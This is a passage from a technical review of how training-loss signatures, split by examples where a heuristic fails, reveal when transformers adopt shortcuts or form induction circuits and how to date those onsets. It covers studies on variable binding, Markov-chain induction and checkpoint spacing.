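$$L_{\text{follow}} = -\ln c, \qquad L_{\text{break}} = \ln(N-1) - \ln(1-c)$$

A model that can't tell the two kinds of example apart minimizes its average loss when its confidence $c$ equals $a$, the share of examples on which the heuristic is right. Here, training should therefore push $c$ towards 56%, where the loss on breaking examples is 3.0 nats. Above about 95% confidence, the model's average loss would be higher than if it guessed.

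Now suppose that a new mechanism always finds the right answer and moves a share of the probability onto it, scaling down everything else.

| State of the model | Loss, following | Loss, breaking | Average loss | Top choice on breaking examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses evenly | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 | right 10% of the time |
| Trusts the heuristic 90% | 0.11 | 4.50 | 2.04 | always wrong |
| Trusts the heuristic 56% | 0.58 | 3.02 | 1.65 | always wrong |
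| Same, with a third of the probability moved by the new mechanism | 0.35 | 1.01 | 0.64 | always wrong |
| Gives the right answer 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | always right |

The loss on examples where the heuristic gives the wrong answer rises as the heuristic forms and falls when something overrides it. In the fourth row, that loss has dropped by 2 nats, but accuracy is still zero because the heuristic's answer remains slightly more probable than the right one (0.373 against 0.366).

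The rise in loss helps identify the heuristic, much as the increased loss on "Potter" after "Mrs" helped identify the induction circuit. To check the guess about the heuristic, the tester can also track the probability the model assigns to the heuristic's wrong answer. If that probability doesn't increase, the loss on the breaking examples may have risen for some other reason.

A fall is less specific than a rise. If the model's trust in the heuristic drops from 90% to 56%, the loss on breaking examples falls from 4.5 to 3.0 nats without any new mechanism. One way to rule this out is to combine the two losses:

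$$e^{-L_{\text{follow}}} + (N-1)\,e^{-L_{\text{break}}} \le 1$$

This holds for any model that uses only the heuristic, provided that the model is equally confident on both kinds of example and that the other answers are equally likely to be right when the heuristic is wrong. The first term is at most the probability the model puts on the heuristic's answer, and the second is at most the probability it puts on everything else. The sum is exactly 1 in the second and third rows of the table but about 4 in the fourth, so in the fourth row the model must be using something besides the heuristic.

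### Following variables through short programs

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) describes how a transformer moved from heuristics to a general mechanism during training. The model has 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, and it was trained on 450,000 programs of 17 lines each. The first 16 lines each set a variable equal to a digit or to an earlier variable, and the model must give the value of the variable named in the last line.

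The answer is at the end of a chain of one to four assignments. If the program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q and the query is for z, the model has to go from z to q, q to b, and b to 8. Other lines form chains that are unrelated to the answer or branch off from the relevant one.

| Training steps | Overall accuracy | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | Predicts a digit, but has no system for choosing it |
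| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Picks the digit on the first line or, in some cases, the second |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | over 99% | Follows the chain of assignments |

The first line always contains a digit because it has no earlier variable to refer to. The program generator is also biased toward long chains, which tend to start near the top. Picking an early digit therefore gives the right answer surprisingly often, especially for questions that need several steps.

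Overall accuracy jumps twice, but the jumps don't show what the model learned, so Wu and colleagues split accuracy by the line that holds the answer. In the second phase, accuracy rose above 90% for answers on line 1 and to about 65% for answers on line 2. The earlier heuristic gives the wrong answer when the answer is on a later line, and the model became accurate on all lines only in the third phase. Five more runs with different random seeds went through the same three phases at similar times.

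Wu and colleagues report accuracy rather than loss, so they don't show directly whether the loss on breaking examples rose in the second phase. The calculation above suggests that it should have, since the programs also have ten possible answers. A test based on their programs would work better if it compared digits rather than line numbers. If the answer is on line 9, line 1 still has about a one in ten chance of holding the same digit, in which case the heuristic gives the right answer by accident.

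For each program, Wu and colleagues made a copy with a different digit at the start of the relevant chain. They ran the model on both, then replaced the activations at one layer and token in the original run with those from the altered run. If the model then gave the new digit, that location carried the information that determined its answer.

When the answer was on a later line, the digit's information moved along the chain through layers 6 to 9, one assignment at a time. When the answer was on line 1 and the question needed more than one step, the information instead went straight to the end of the program in the first layer, as in the second phase. Swapping activations there changed the answer more than 80% of the time at every stage of training after the heuristic had formed, whereas the line-2 heuristic faded.

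The general mechanism was thus built on top of the line-1 heuristic and overrode it only where necessary. A falling loss on examples where the heuristic gives the wrong answer shows when the override developed, but not whether the heuristic is still there. The loss on programs with the answer on line 1 doesn't show this either, because both mechanisms predict the same digit.

Wu and colleagues did reveal the heuristic without looking inside the model, by testing the finished model on a different set of inputs, programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high at all lengths when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when the answer was on line 1, it dropped sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. The questions that seemed easiest had become the hardest because the model still answered them with a shortcut that worked only at about the length it had seen in training.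 Testing for a surviving heuristic therefore requires inputs on which the heuristic gives the wrong answer, even if the correct rule would give the same answer as before.

### A rule error that stays flat while the loss falls

A model can also improve for a long time without getting better at the rule of interest. Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer, one attention head and only two numbers per vector. Its vocabulary is the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign. The token after each plus sign is always the most recent even number, so "5 3 8 7 +" continues with 8. All other tokens are random.

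Mahajne and Moldwin tracked the rule error, which is the share of plus signs after which the model's top choice is wrong. It stayed near the chance level of about 90% for the first 7,500 of 20,000 training steps, then dropped to nearly zero. The average loss fell throughout, most steeply in the first 2,000 steps. They say the model first learned how common each token is and how to distinguish the plus sign from the numbers.

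By a rough calculation, the average loss can fall by about 0.3 nats in this way. Since a plus sign never follows another, three positions in 13 come directly after one. If the model learns only that an even number comes next, it has six candidates instead of 12, and its loss at those positions falls from 2.48 to 1.79 nats. At the other positions, learning that the plus sign is the most common token lowers the loss by about 0.2 nats. With only these two gains, the model is still wrong after five plus signs out of six. Learning the rule itself lowers the average loss by another 0.4 nats.

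The average loss alone would therefore have given a false alarm, since it fell fastest thousands of steps before the model followed the rule. But the rule error also misses some progress. It stayed flat while the model narrowed the candidates from 12 to six, because this narrowing barely changes the top choice. Plotting the loss separately for the positions after a plus sign would show both changes.

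It would help to divide those positions further by how many different even numbers the visible context contains. If there is only one, a model can succeed by copying any even number it finds, but if there are several, only a model that copies the most recent one is reliably right. Mahajne and Moldwin trained one model from one seed, so the figure of 7,500 steps may not hold for other runs.

### Measuring the distance from each candidate rule

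Dividing examples into two groups works when each rule gives a single answer, but many rules give probabilities instead. For these rules, *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) compares the model's whole output distribution with the distribution each candidate rule would produce.

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a rule that gives answer $y$ the probability $r(y)$ and a model that gives it $m(y)$, one version is

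$$D(r \,\|\, m) = \sum_y r(y)\,\ln\frac{r(y)}{m(y)}$$

The divergence between a rule's predictions and the model's is zero if the two distributions are identical. Otherwise, it is the extra loss the model would have, compared with a perfect predictor, on data that followed the rule. If the rule puts all its probability on one answer, the divergence is the model's loss on that answer. On a breaking example, where the heuristic gives the wrong answer, the model's loss is then the divergence from the correct rule, and the loss it would have if the heuristic were right is the divergence from the heuristic.

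Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 100 tokens, with two or three different tokens to choose from. A Markov chain generates each sequence, which means that the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Every sequence has its own randomly chosen probabilities, so the model has to estimate them from the context. They compared the model with three rules:

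- The uniform rule gives every token the same probability.
- The in-context unigram rule counts how often each token has occurred in the sequence so far.
- The in-context bigram rule counts only what followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

The bigram rule is close to optimal, and a statistical version of the induction circuit can implement it. Its counts come from the context, unlike the unigram and bigram statistics that models learn from the training data early on.

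Suppose the sequence so far is A A A A A A A B B B. Both rules add one to each count to avoid probabilities of zero. The unigram rule then gives B a probability of 4/12, or 0.33, of coming next. The first two Bs were each followed by another B, so the bigram rule gives B a probability of 3/4, or 0.75. The table shows how far two possible model outputs are from each rule's prediction.

| Model's probability for B | Divergence from uniform (0.50) | From unigram (0.33) | From bigram (0.75) |
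|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.041 | 0.002 | 0.315 |
| 0.70 | 0.087 | 0.285 | 0.006 |

During training, the models' predictions began near the uniform rule and moved close to the unigram rule. The loss then levelled off at almost exactly the unigram rule's loss. Later, it dropped again, and the predictions' divergence from the bigram rule fell while their divergence from the unigram rule rose. The attention patterns changed to those of an induction circuit. Ten runs went through the same stages at somewhat different times. One-layer transformers never did better than the unigram rule, even with eight times as much training.

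The opposite movement of the two divergences is stronger evidence than the drop in loss, because it shows which rule the model's predictions moved away from and which they moved toward. The method also works for longer series of rules. When the next token depended on the previous two, a larger model passed through uniform, unigram, bigram and trigram stages, in that order.

Edelman and colleagues also built a test set of chains in which all tokens are equally common in the long run, so the unigram rule, which counts tokens, does no better than guessing. In another test set, tokens are drawn independently, so the unigram rule is correct. Comparing a model's losses on the two sets shows whether it depends on the unigram rule, without computing its divergence from any rule.

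A small divergence shows only that a rule fits better than the others on the list. In the example, a model halfway between the unigram and bigram rules would give B a probability of 0.54, and the nearest candidate would be the uniform rule, even though the model isn't following it. Averaging over many different sequences makes such false matches less likely, because the rules disagree in different ways on each. A rule missing from the list can still fit better than all the candidates.

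### When the training data never separate the rules

In the programs and the Markov chains, the heuristic fails often during training, so replacing it lowers the training loss substantially. If the heuristic never fails in training, it is much harder to predict whether the model will replace it.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied this with two rules for turning statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, which requires knowing the sentence's structure. A simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Both rules turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", but the simpler rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

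The training questions were all of the first kind. Training also included copying statements, which could have a clause between the subject and its verb. Qin and colleagues varied the proportion of statements with such a clause, trained models from 50 random seeds on each mixture, and checked accuracy every 2,000 steps.

All the models reached 100% accuracy on new questions of the kind seen in training. On the breaking examples, accuracy depended on both the data and the seed. When the training data had no statements with a clause in the middle, no model learned the correct rule, whatever the seed. With a mixture of statement types, some runs settled at 100% and others at 0%, and many kept swinging between high and low accuracy. A model can score 0% on this test only by consistently applying the other rule.

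Because of these swings, a drop in loss on breaking examples between two checkpoints might be the start of a lasting change or might soon reverse, and it takes several later checkpoints to tell which. Qin and colleagues measure a run's instability by the average absolute change in accuracy between successive checkpoints, and the same formula works for loss. In runs that changed little by this measure, the model had almost always learned to apply a single rule consistently, unless the copied statements had so little variety that it memorised their structures.

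Even among runs that reach the correct rule, the timing can vary widely. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) tracked individual attention heads as they moved from a shortcut to the true rule. In two-layer models with one head per layer, the first head to switch did so at epoch (pass through the training data) 3,226 on average, with a spread of 3,605 epochs between seeds. With two heads per layer, the average fell to 960, but the spread was still larger than the average.

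### A second heuristic that passes the test

Good performance on examples designed to break a heuristic rules out that heuristic, but not others. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) constructed a case in which two different rules pass every ordinary test.

Each artificial document states one value for something several times and later states a new value once. Other statements fill the rest of the document, and the model has to give the current value. The intended rule is "take the most recent value", but "take the rarest value" gives the same answer in every training document. The transformers, which had 26 million parameters each, could at first also use an easier rule, copying the value at a fixed distance from the end.

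If the answer is equally likely to be at any of three distances, the heuristic of always using the same distance is right only a third of the time. In the two settings with three distances, the models' accuracy plateaued within 2% of that limit.

Liao and Liang tested whether the models could already look values up by measuring accuracy on repeated statements earlier in the document, where the fixed-distance rule doesn't help. Four of the five settings they examined closely had a plateau, and accuracy during the plateau was between 0.1% and 4.6%. It later jumped above 95% between two consecutive evaluations.

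All 75 runs ended with at least 99.9% accuracy, so accuracy alone could not show whether they used recency or rarity. Liao and Liang separated the two by editing test documents. They kept the first statement of the old value and changed its repetitions to the new value, which made the old value the rarest while the new value remained the most recent. They measured whether the edit raised the probability of the old value relative to the new one, as the rarity rule predicts.

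The results varied widely between runs that differed only in random seed. In one setting, the edit had the effect predicted by the rarity rule in 10% of documents for one seed, 48% for another and 98% for the third. The three runs were equally accurate on unedited documents. Liao and Liang explain that both rules have identical losses on all the training data, so the training loss does not favor either.

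The models stopped using the fixed-distance rule at more consistent times. With three repetitions of the old value, this happened after 4,220 to 6,100 steps on average, depending on the seed. With eight, it happened after 740 to 1,180 steps. One can therefore use a loss signature to date a change fairly well without knowing which rule replaced the heuristic.

A test that separates two rules is meaningful only once the model can do what both rules require, so testing on the edited documents too early is misleading. In 32 of the 75 runs, models tested before the jump seemed to clearly favour values that occur often. They could not yet look up values at all, so the result was not evidence of how they chose between them.

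A model can also pass many tests by combining simple heuristics rather than using one general rule. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) examined how language models answer questions such as "226 − 68 =" and found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern and make the matching answers slightly more likely. One neuron, for example, raises the probability of answers between 150 and 180 when the result falls in that range. In an 8-billion-parameter model, 91% of the most important neurons fitted heuristics of this general kind.

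When one of these heuristics gets an example wrong, several others often get it right. If the loss on that example falls, the model may have learned a general method for subtraction or just a few more patterns. To distinguish these, the tester needs examples that many of the heuristics get wrong, or examples far from the training data. For example, Wu and colleagues trained a model on programs with chains of at most four assignments, and it stayed accurate on chains of up to 13 as long as the answer wasn't on the first two lines. Patterns learned for particular chain lengths would be unlikely to work on such long chains.

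### Finding enough suitable examples

All of this requires first guessing the heuristic. The model's mistakes are a good source of guesses, since a heuristic repeatedly produces the same kind of mistake. It also helps to count how often a rule works in the training data, because a model is more likely to learn a rule that is nearly always right. In MNLI, the dataset used to train their models, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that support the word-overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it.

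Those counts also show that natural breaking examples can be scarce. If the loss on individual examples has a standard deviation of 2 nats, an average over 261 of them has a standard error of 0.12 nats, which is small enough to detect a large rise or fall. MNLI has only 58 examples that go against the narrowest of the three heuristics, so the standard error there is 0.26 nats. Also, 133 of the 261 examples have a negation in the first sentence but not in the second. A model could get these right by learning that such sentences contradict each other, while still relying on word overlap everywhere else.

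Writing new examples provides enough of them but can make the text unnatural, and a high loss may then reflect only the odd wording. HANS reduces this risk by using templates with the same vocabulary to generate both examples where the heuristic is right and examples where it is wrong. It also uses only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions. If the sentences were merely strange, the models should have struggled with both kinds of example.

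The templates should also be varied, and the results for each should be kept separate. BERT, the strongest model that McCoy and colleagues tested, was right 39% of the time on one type of word-overlap example, such as whether "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" implies that the actor saw the doctor. It was right 0% of the time on sentences with the subject and object swapped. An average over both types could improve during training because the model had learned something about the word "and", even if it still handled word order the same way.

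## How early the signatures appear compared with the circuit itself

A loss signature can appear before, at the same time as, or after the circuit. All three can be true of a single training run, because "the circuit" can mean the first weights that change or the finished pair of heads. The order also depends on how one decides from a curve when something appeared.

### Rules for dating an onset

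The onset of a measurement is the point in training at which it first leaves its earlier trend. Turning this into a number takes a rule, and Aoyama and colleagues mention three that researchers use:

- **Fixed threshold:** the first checkpoint at which the measure passes a chosen value.
- **Steepest point:** the checkpoint around which the measure changes fastest.
- **First knot:** the joint between the first two pieces when one fits three connected straight lines to the curve, for the flat start, the rise and the final plateau.

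Aoyama and colleagues use the first knot. The steepest point really dates the middle of a change, so it comes later.

The choice can reverse the apparent order of two events. Suppose that a prefix-matching score and the improvement in second-copy loss, each measured as a percentage of its total change, both follow logistic curves with midpoints at step 1,000. The score has a time scale of 100 steps and the loss has one of 50, so the loss changes twice as fast.

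| Rule | Prefix-matching score | Second-copy loss | Apparent order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First knot | step 740 | step 870 | circuit leads by 130 steps |
| 10% of the total change | step 780 | step 890 | circuit leads by 110 steps |
| Steepest point | step 1,000 | step 1,000 | they coincide |
| 90% of the total change | step 1,220 | step 1,110 | loss leads by 110 steps |

Anyone comparing two onsets should therefore apply the same rule to both, choose it beforehand and check whether another rule gives the same order.

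How early a signature appears also depends on the units plotted. If the second-copy loss falls from 10.8 nats to zero, it is halfway down when the correct token has a probability of only 0.45%. A plot of the probability itself would still look flat at that point, and top-choice accuracy could still be zero. Plotting the curve against the logarithm of training time, rather than training time itself, also moves its steepest point later.

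Most of these rules also can't be applied until the change is over, because they require fitting the final plateau or computing 10% of the total change. An alarm that runs during training can use only past losses. It could, for example, extrapolate the earlier trend and wait for two successive checkpoints that differ from it by more than three standard errors. Such an alarm goes off later than the first knot, so a signature that leads by 130 steps in hindsight may give no usable warning.

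### What the gaps between checkpoints hide

If a measure is flat at one checkpoint and has clearly risen at the next, its onset lies between them. When two measures first rise at the same checkpoint, either could have started first, by up to the full interval between checkpoints. Fitting a knot can give a date within that interval, but the date is inferred from the shape of the fitted lines, not observed.

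Checkpoint spacing limits how precisely "the same window" can be understood in the work of Olsson and colleagues. Their small models had 200 evenly spaced checkpoints, which would have revealed a delay of a few hundred million tokens between the formation of induction heads and the rise in the in-context learning score. Their large models had only 14 or 15 checkpoints, saved each time the number of training tokens doubled. Between the checkpoints at 2.15 and 4.3 billion tokens, the heads could have formed two billion tokens before or after the score rose, and the plots would look the same.

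Olsson and colleagues also made an architectural change that shifted when the bump in the loss appeared, and the heads and the score shifted with it. This strengthens the case that the bump and the score are connected to the heads, but it doesn't show which comes first.

Accounts differ on when the window occurs. Aoyama and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues for a range of 1 to 3 billion tokens instead of 2.5 to 5 billion.

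### One small model followed stage by stage

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed record of the order of events. They trained a much smaller model, a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters and no MLP layers, on ordinary text. They divided the run into five stages and measured the model's outputs and internal parts throughout.

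| Training steps | Main change in the outputs | Main change inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predictions approach bigram statistics | None singled out |
| 900 to 6,500 | Common sequences of three and four tokens become easier to predict | The model starts to depend on position information, and the future circuit's heads begin to compose |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | None singled out | Two first-layer heads attend more to the previous token |
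| 8,500 to 17,000 | The ICL score falls (in this version, a lower score means more gain from context) | Two second-layer heads gain high prefix-matching scores |
| After 17,000 | None found | None found |

Two heads compose when the later one reads from the same directions in each position's vector that the earlier one writes to. One can compute this from the weights without running the model. Hoogland and colleagues found that the heads that would become previous-token heads and induction heads began to compose in the stage from 900 to 6,500 steps. That stage ended 2,000 steps before the start of the one in which the prefix-matching score rose. They describe this as groundwork laid before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns.

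That description holds only in a narrow sense, because the outputs did change in this stage as the model learned common sequences, and some first-layer heads already attended somewhat more to the previous token. The extra gain from late context and the attention pattern of an induction head had not yet appeared. Hoogland and colleagues knew which heads to look at because they had seen the end of the run. In an unfinished run, other pairs of heads may compose for other reasons, so nobody could be sure which pair would become the circuit.

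In this run, the weights changed first, and the attention pattern and the loss signature appeared later, at roughly the same time. The prefix-matching score rose and the ICL score fell in the same stage, but that stage lasted 8,500 steps, so the two changes may not have started together.

Hoogland and colleagues drew the stage boundaries from another internal measure, the local learning coefficient. It describes how much freedom the weights have to vary without raising the loss. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, and leaving aside a logarithmic factor,

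$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the coefficient. For a model with a single weight, if the loss rises with the square of the distance from the minimum, the range of good settings shrinks as $\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss rises with the fourth power, the valley is flatter and $\lambda$ is 1/4. If the weight has no effect at all, $\lambda$ is zero.

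Nobody can compute these volumes for a real network, so Hoogland and colleagues estimate the coefficient by sampling. From each checkpoint $w^*$ they take many noisy steps that stay close to it, average the loss $\ell_n$ over the places they visit, and compare it with the loss at the checkpoint:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\ell_n(w)\right] - \ell_n(w^*)\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples and $\beta$ sets how strongly sampling is weighted toward low losses. A large rise in loss means the checkpoint is in a narrow valley. The stage boundaries are where the smoothed curve of $\hat\lambda$ against the logarithm of training time is flat.

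This measure can detect a reorganisation before anyone has described the mechanism. For example, after rising earlier, the coefficient fell between 6,500 and 8,500 steps, as the previous-token heads were forming. But computing it requires the weights, because the sampler has to move them. It also doesn't identify what changed, and finding a flat stretch requires checkpoints on both sides of it. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to show up in this way. Strictly, the coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a model in mid-training has not reached, though they obtained stable estimates by keeping the sampler close to the checkpoint.

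### Why the loss waits for every part

The clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues help explain how the weights can change long before the loss. Clamping means supplying part of the computation ready-made at every step of training, while the network learns the rest in the usual way. In their image-labelling task, they restricted the second layer to a single induction head, then supplied different parts of its circuit:

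| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Shape of the loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop that takes about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a sharper drop that takes about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | The previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop that takes about 50,000 iterations |
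| The previous-token step and copying | Matching | Closer to a smooth exponential fall |
| The previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |

The sudden drop therefore seems to need at least two unfinished parts that depend on each other. Singh and colleagues divide the circuit into three sub-circuits: the previous-token step, matching the current token to an earlier one, and copying the answer to the output. Supplying only the previous-token head's attention pattern barely changed the curve, even though researchers often use that pattern to track the circuit's progress.

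They illustrate the interaction with a toy model in which the output is a product of three learned quantities. In its simplest form, each quantity is a single number with a target of 1, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\,(1-abc)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc)$$

How fast $a$ grows depends on $b$ and $c$. While both are near zero, improving $a$ hardly lowers the loss, so training hardly changes it.

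If all three numbers start at 0.01, their product takes about 99 units of time to reach 0.5. After 90 units, each number has grown tenfold, to 0.1, but the product is only 0.001 and the loss has fallen by 0.2%. If one of the three is fixed at its target from the start, the product reaches 0.5 in 4.6 units, and if two are fixed, it takes 0.7.

An internal measure that tracked only $a$ would therefore increase tenfold before the loss changed much. The measure would still need to be precise, because noise in a real attention head could easily hide a rise from 0.01 to 0.1.

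A test targeted at the circuit's effect on outputs can shorten the delay, but it needs many tokens to detect the circuit early. Attention heads act on the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Suppose a finished circuit would add 15 to the score of the correct token on repeated random sequences. At a thousandth of its full strength, it adds 0.015, which lowers the loss on that token by about 0.015 nats. If the difference between a token's loss in a repeated sequence and its loss after an unrelated first half has a standard deviation of 1 nat, then 1,000 sequences of 50 tokens would reveal this effect at about three standard errors. When each part of the circuit is half as strong, the effect is one eighth the size, and detecting it takes 64 times as many tokens.

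The experiments also show why the same circuit can form at different times on different data. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of image classes, matching became harder to learn and the drop in loss came later. When they increased the number of labels, the model learned to match as quickly as before but took much longer to learn to copy, which also delayed the drop. They suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models because copying would take longer to learn.

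### Plateaus at partial solutions

The model has usually learned something by the time it reaches the plateau. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, there were five possible labels, so uniform guessing would give a loss of $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats. The loss had already fallen from there to 0.69 at the plateau. This change in the outputs came well before the induction heads formed.

Singh and colleagues cut the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output at successive checkpoints. They found that early in training those heads lowered the loss by themselves, perhaps through skip-trigrams, but by the end they no longer did. The early fall in loss, from 1.61 to 0.69 nats, therefore did not come from an early form of the induction circuit. An alarm triggered by that fall would have gone off early, but a one-layer model could also trigger it, even though such a model cannot build the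 circuit.

In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) explain why training lingers at such partial solutions. They study sequences in which the next token depends on the $n-1$ tokens before it, with new probabilities for every sequence. A model can still predict the next token, though less accurately, from only the last $k-1$ tokens, where $k<n$. It finds earlier occurrences of those tokens in the sequence and counts what followed. For $k=2$, this is the in-context bigram rule.

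Let $s$ be the short stretch of tokens that the model uses and $x$ the whole sequence. Varre and colleagues show that if every small change to the weights affects the prediction only in ways that depend on $s$ and on the sequence's underlying probabilities, the gradient of the average loss takes the form

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left\langle\, p_\theta(x) - p(\cdot \mid s),\; g(s)\,\right\rangle$$

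Here $p_\theta$ is the model's prediction, $p(\cdot \mid s)$ is the true distribution of the next token given $s$, and $g$ describes how the logarithm of the prediction changes with the weights. Once the model predicts as well as possible from $s$ alone, the first term is zero and so is the gradient.

All the remaining errors depend on older tokens, and no small adjustment can yet make use of those tokens. The heads that would fetch them are switched off, and the next layer would not use their output. Changing only the heads or only the next layer does nothing, just as improving $a$ does nothing in the toy model when $b$ and $c$ are zero.

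The gradient vanishes only for infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights, so Varre and colleagues call these solutions near-stationary. In a real run, noise or curvature eventually moves the weights away. Their proof covers a simplified transformer and describes the loss landscape at those points, so it explains why there is a plateau but not how long it lasts.

They trained a model on 32-token sequences drawn from five possible tokens, where each token depends on the previous two. At first, both first-layer heads attended evenly to all earlier tokens. On the next plateau, both attended to the previous token, and the model behaved like the bigram rule. Then one head switched to the token two places back, and the loss fell to the level of the full rule.

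Someone with only the losses can calculate the loss of each simpler rule on the evaluation sequences without any model. If the training loss plateaus at one of those levels, that suggests which partial solution the model has reached and how far the loss will fall next. This is much harder on natural text because many skills develop at once and their plateaus are hard to tell apart.

### What sets the length of the wait

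Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derive a waiting time for a simplified two-layer transformer. The model sees $N$ pairs of items and labels, then one of the items again, and has to give its label. They proved that training from zero changes the weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever the model's size. In their experiments only three of these grew large, and together the three make up an induction head:

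| Part | What it does | Order of emergence | Time to emerge grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output step | Passes on what the second layer retrieves | first | $N$ |
| Matching step | Makes the query attend to the label that follows its match | second | $N^2$ |
| Previous-token step | Makes each label attend to the item before it | last | $N^2$ |

A part counts as having emerged when its strength first exceeds a fixed threshold of one half. By this measure, the time the whole circuit takes to emerge grows with the square of the number of pairs, so doubling the pairs roughly quadruples the wait.

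The output step can develop alone because it lowers the loss slightly even before either layer has learned where to attend. At that stage, the second layer retrieves an average of everything in the context, including the right label, and the output step passes it on. The matching step has much less information to learn from, because the untrained first layer carries only a weak signal of which item came before each label. Once the output and matching steps are in place, the previous-token step receives a strong gradient and develops quickly.

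In this setting the outputs change before any attention pattern does, but the change is small. If the items and labels are perpendicular vectors of length 1, the best such average reduces the squared error by a fraction $1/(2N+3)$ for $N$ pairs, or about 4% for 10 pairs and 0.5% for 100. The early sign is therefore fainter with more pairs, which is also when the wait for the induction head is longest. The model can pass on an average without any matching, so this sign is only weak evidence that an induction head will follow.

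Hoogland and colleagues observed a different order, in which previous-token heads formed before induction heads. The difference in data may explain this. In ordinary text, attending to the previous token also helps predict common sequences, so it is useful before the induction circuit exists, whereas in Muşat and colleagues' task it is useful only as part of the circuit. The parts probably don't form in the same order in every model and dataset.

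The timing proof makes strong assumptions. All weights start at zero, every update uses the whole data distribution, and only the three relevant strengths can change. However, in a model trained with all 19 strengths free to change, the circuit formed in much the same way, only slightly more slowly.

### Predicting the onset in a language model

For real text, Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 models. It gives the number of updates $U$ before the first knot in the prefix-matching score, from the number of texts in each batch, $B$, and the number of tokens in each text, $C$:

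$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Multiplying by $BC$, the number of tokens in each update, gives the onset in training tokens:

$$N_{\text{tokens}} = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Doubling the batch size therefore makes the onset about 23% earlier in updates but about 55% later in tokens. Saying that one run formed its circuit earlier than another means little without specifying whether training is measured in updates or tokens.

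The predicted and observed token counts correlate at $r = .986$ across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, trained with about 500 to 2 million tokens per update. This correlation overstates how well the formula predicts new runs, because it uses the same models that set the exponents and because both token counts include the known factor $BC$. When Aoyama and colleagues predicted the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance.

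They also repeated six settings with three random seeds each. Onsets agreed well between runs with the same setting, with standard deviations of about 2% to 16%. The formula was less accurate, with average onsets ranging from about 25% earlier than predicted to about 50% later.

Longer contexts bring the onset forward in this formula but delay it in the theory of Muşat and colleagues. In ordinary training, a longer text helps by adding more predictions to each update and containing more repeated pairs. Muşat and colleagues exclude both benefits by using the whole data distribution at every step and sequences that always contain exactly one useful match. In their setting, a longer context only adds distractors, which make the match harder to find. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that this difficulty could also delay induction heads in language models once the benefits of longer texts level off.

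When Aoyama and colleagues raised the share of texts with repeated pairs, the prefix-matching score rose more steeply, but its first knot did not move significantly. Under a threshold rule, the steeper rise would have looked like an earlier onset.

### Where to put the checkpoints

For the Pythia models' batch size of 1,024 texts with 2,048 tokens each, the formula gives an onset after about 0.8 billion tokens, or 390 updates.

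Aoyama and colleagues also fitted separate formulas for the other measures. With their less rounded exponents, which move the prefix-matching onset to 409 updates, the predictions for two settings are as follows:

| Measure | 16 texts of 1,024 tokens | 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank on repeated random tokens | 3,410 updates | 324 updates |
| Prefix-matching score | 2,900 updates | 409 updates |
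| Logit attribution | 3,170 updates | 425 updates |
| Accuracy on repeated random tokens | 9,200 updates | 451 updates |

Accuracy comes last in both settings, but its predicted delay shrinks from more than 6,000 updates to about 40. The training settings can therefore strongly affect how long an output measure lags.

Mean rank appears to lag the circuit in the small-batch setting and lead it in the large-batch one. The evidence for a real lead is weak, because the gap of 85 updates is well within the formula's errors and Aoyama and colleagues report that improvement on the copying task always follows the change in the heads. Their checkpoints were also too far apart to measure small differences. In the small-batch setting, checkpoints near the onset were 10 million tokens apart, or about 610 updates, so only the delay in accuracy spans several checkpoints.

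If a run were saved at powers of two, all four predicted onsets would fall between the checkpoints at 256 and 512 updates. A series like OLMo's, which begins at 1,000 updates, would start too late to capture any of them.

For this setting, it would make sense to save a checkpoint every 20 updates from 100 to 800, 36 in all. That range allows for an onset well before or after the predicted one and leaves a flat stretch on each side for the fitted lines. The checkpoints would be about 42 million tokens apart, close to the spacing Olsson and colleagues used for their small models.

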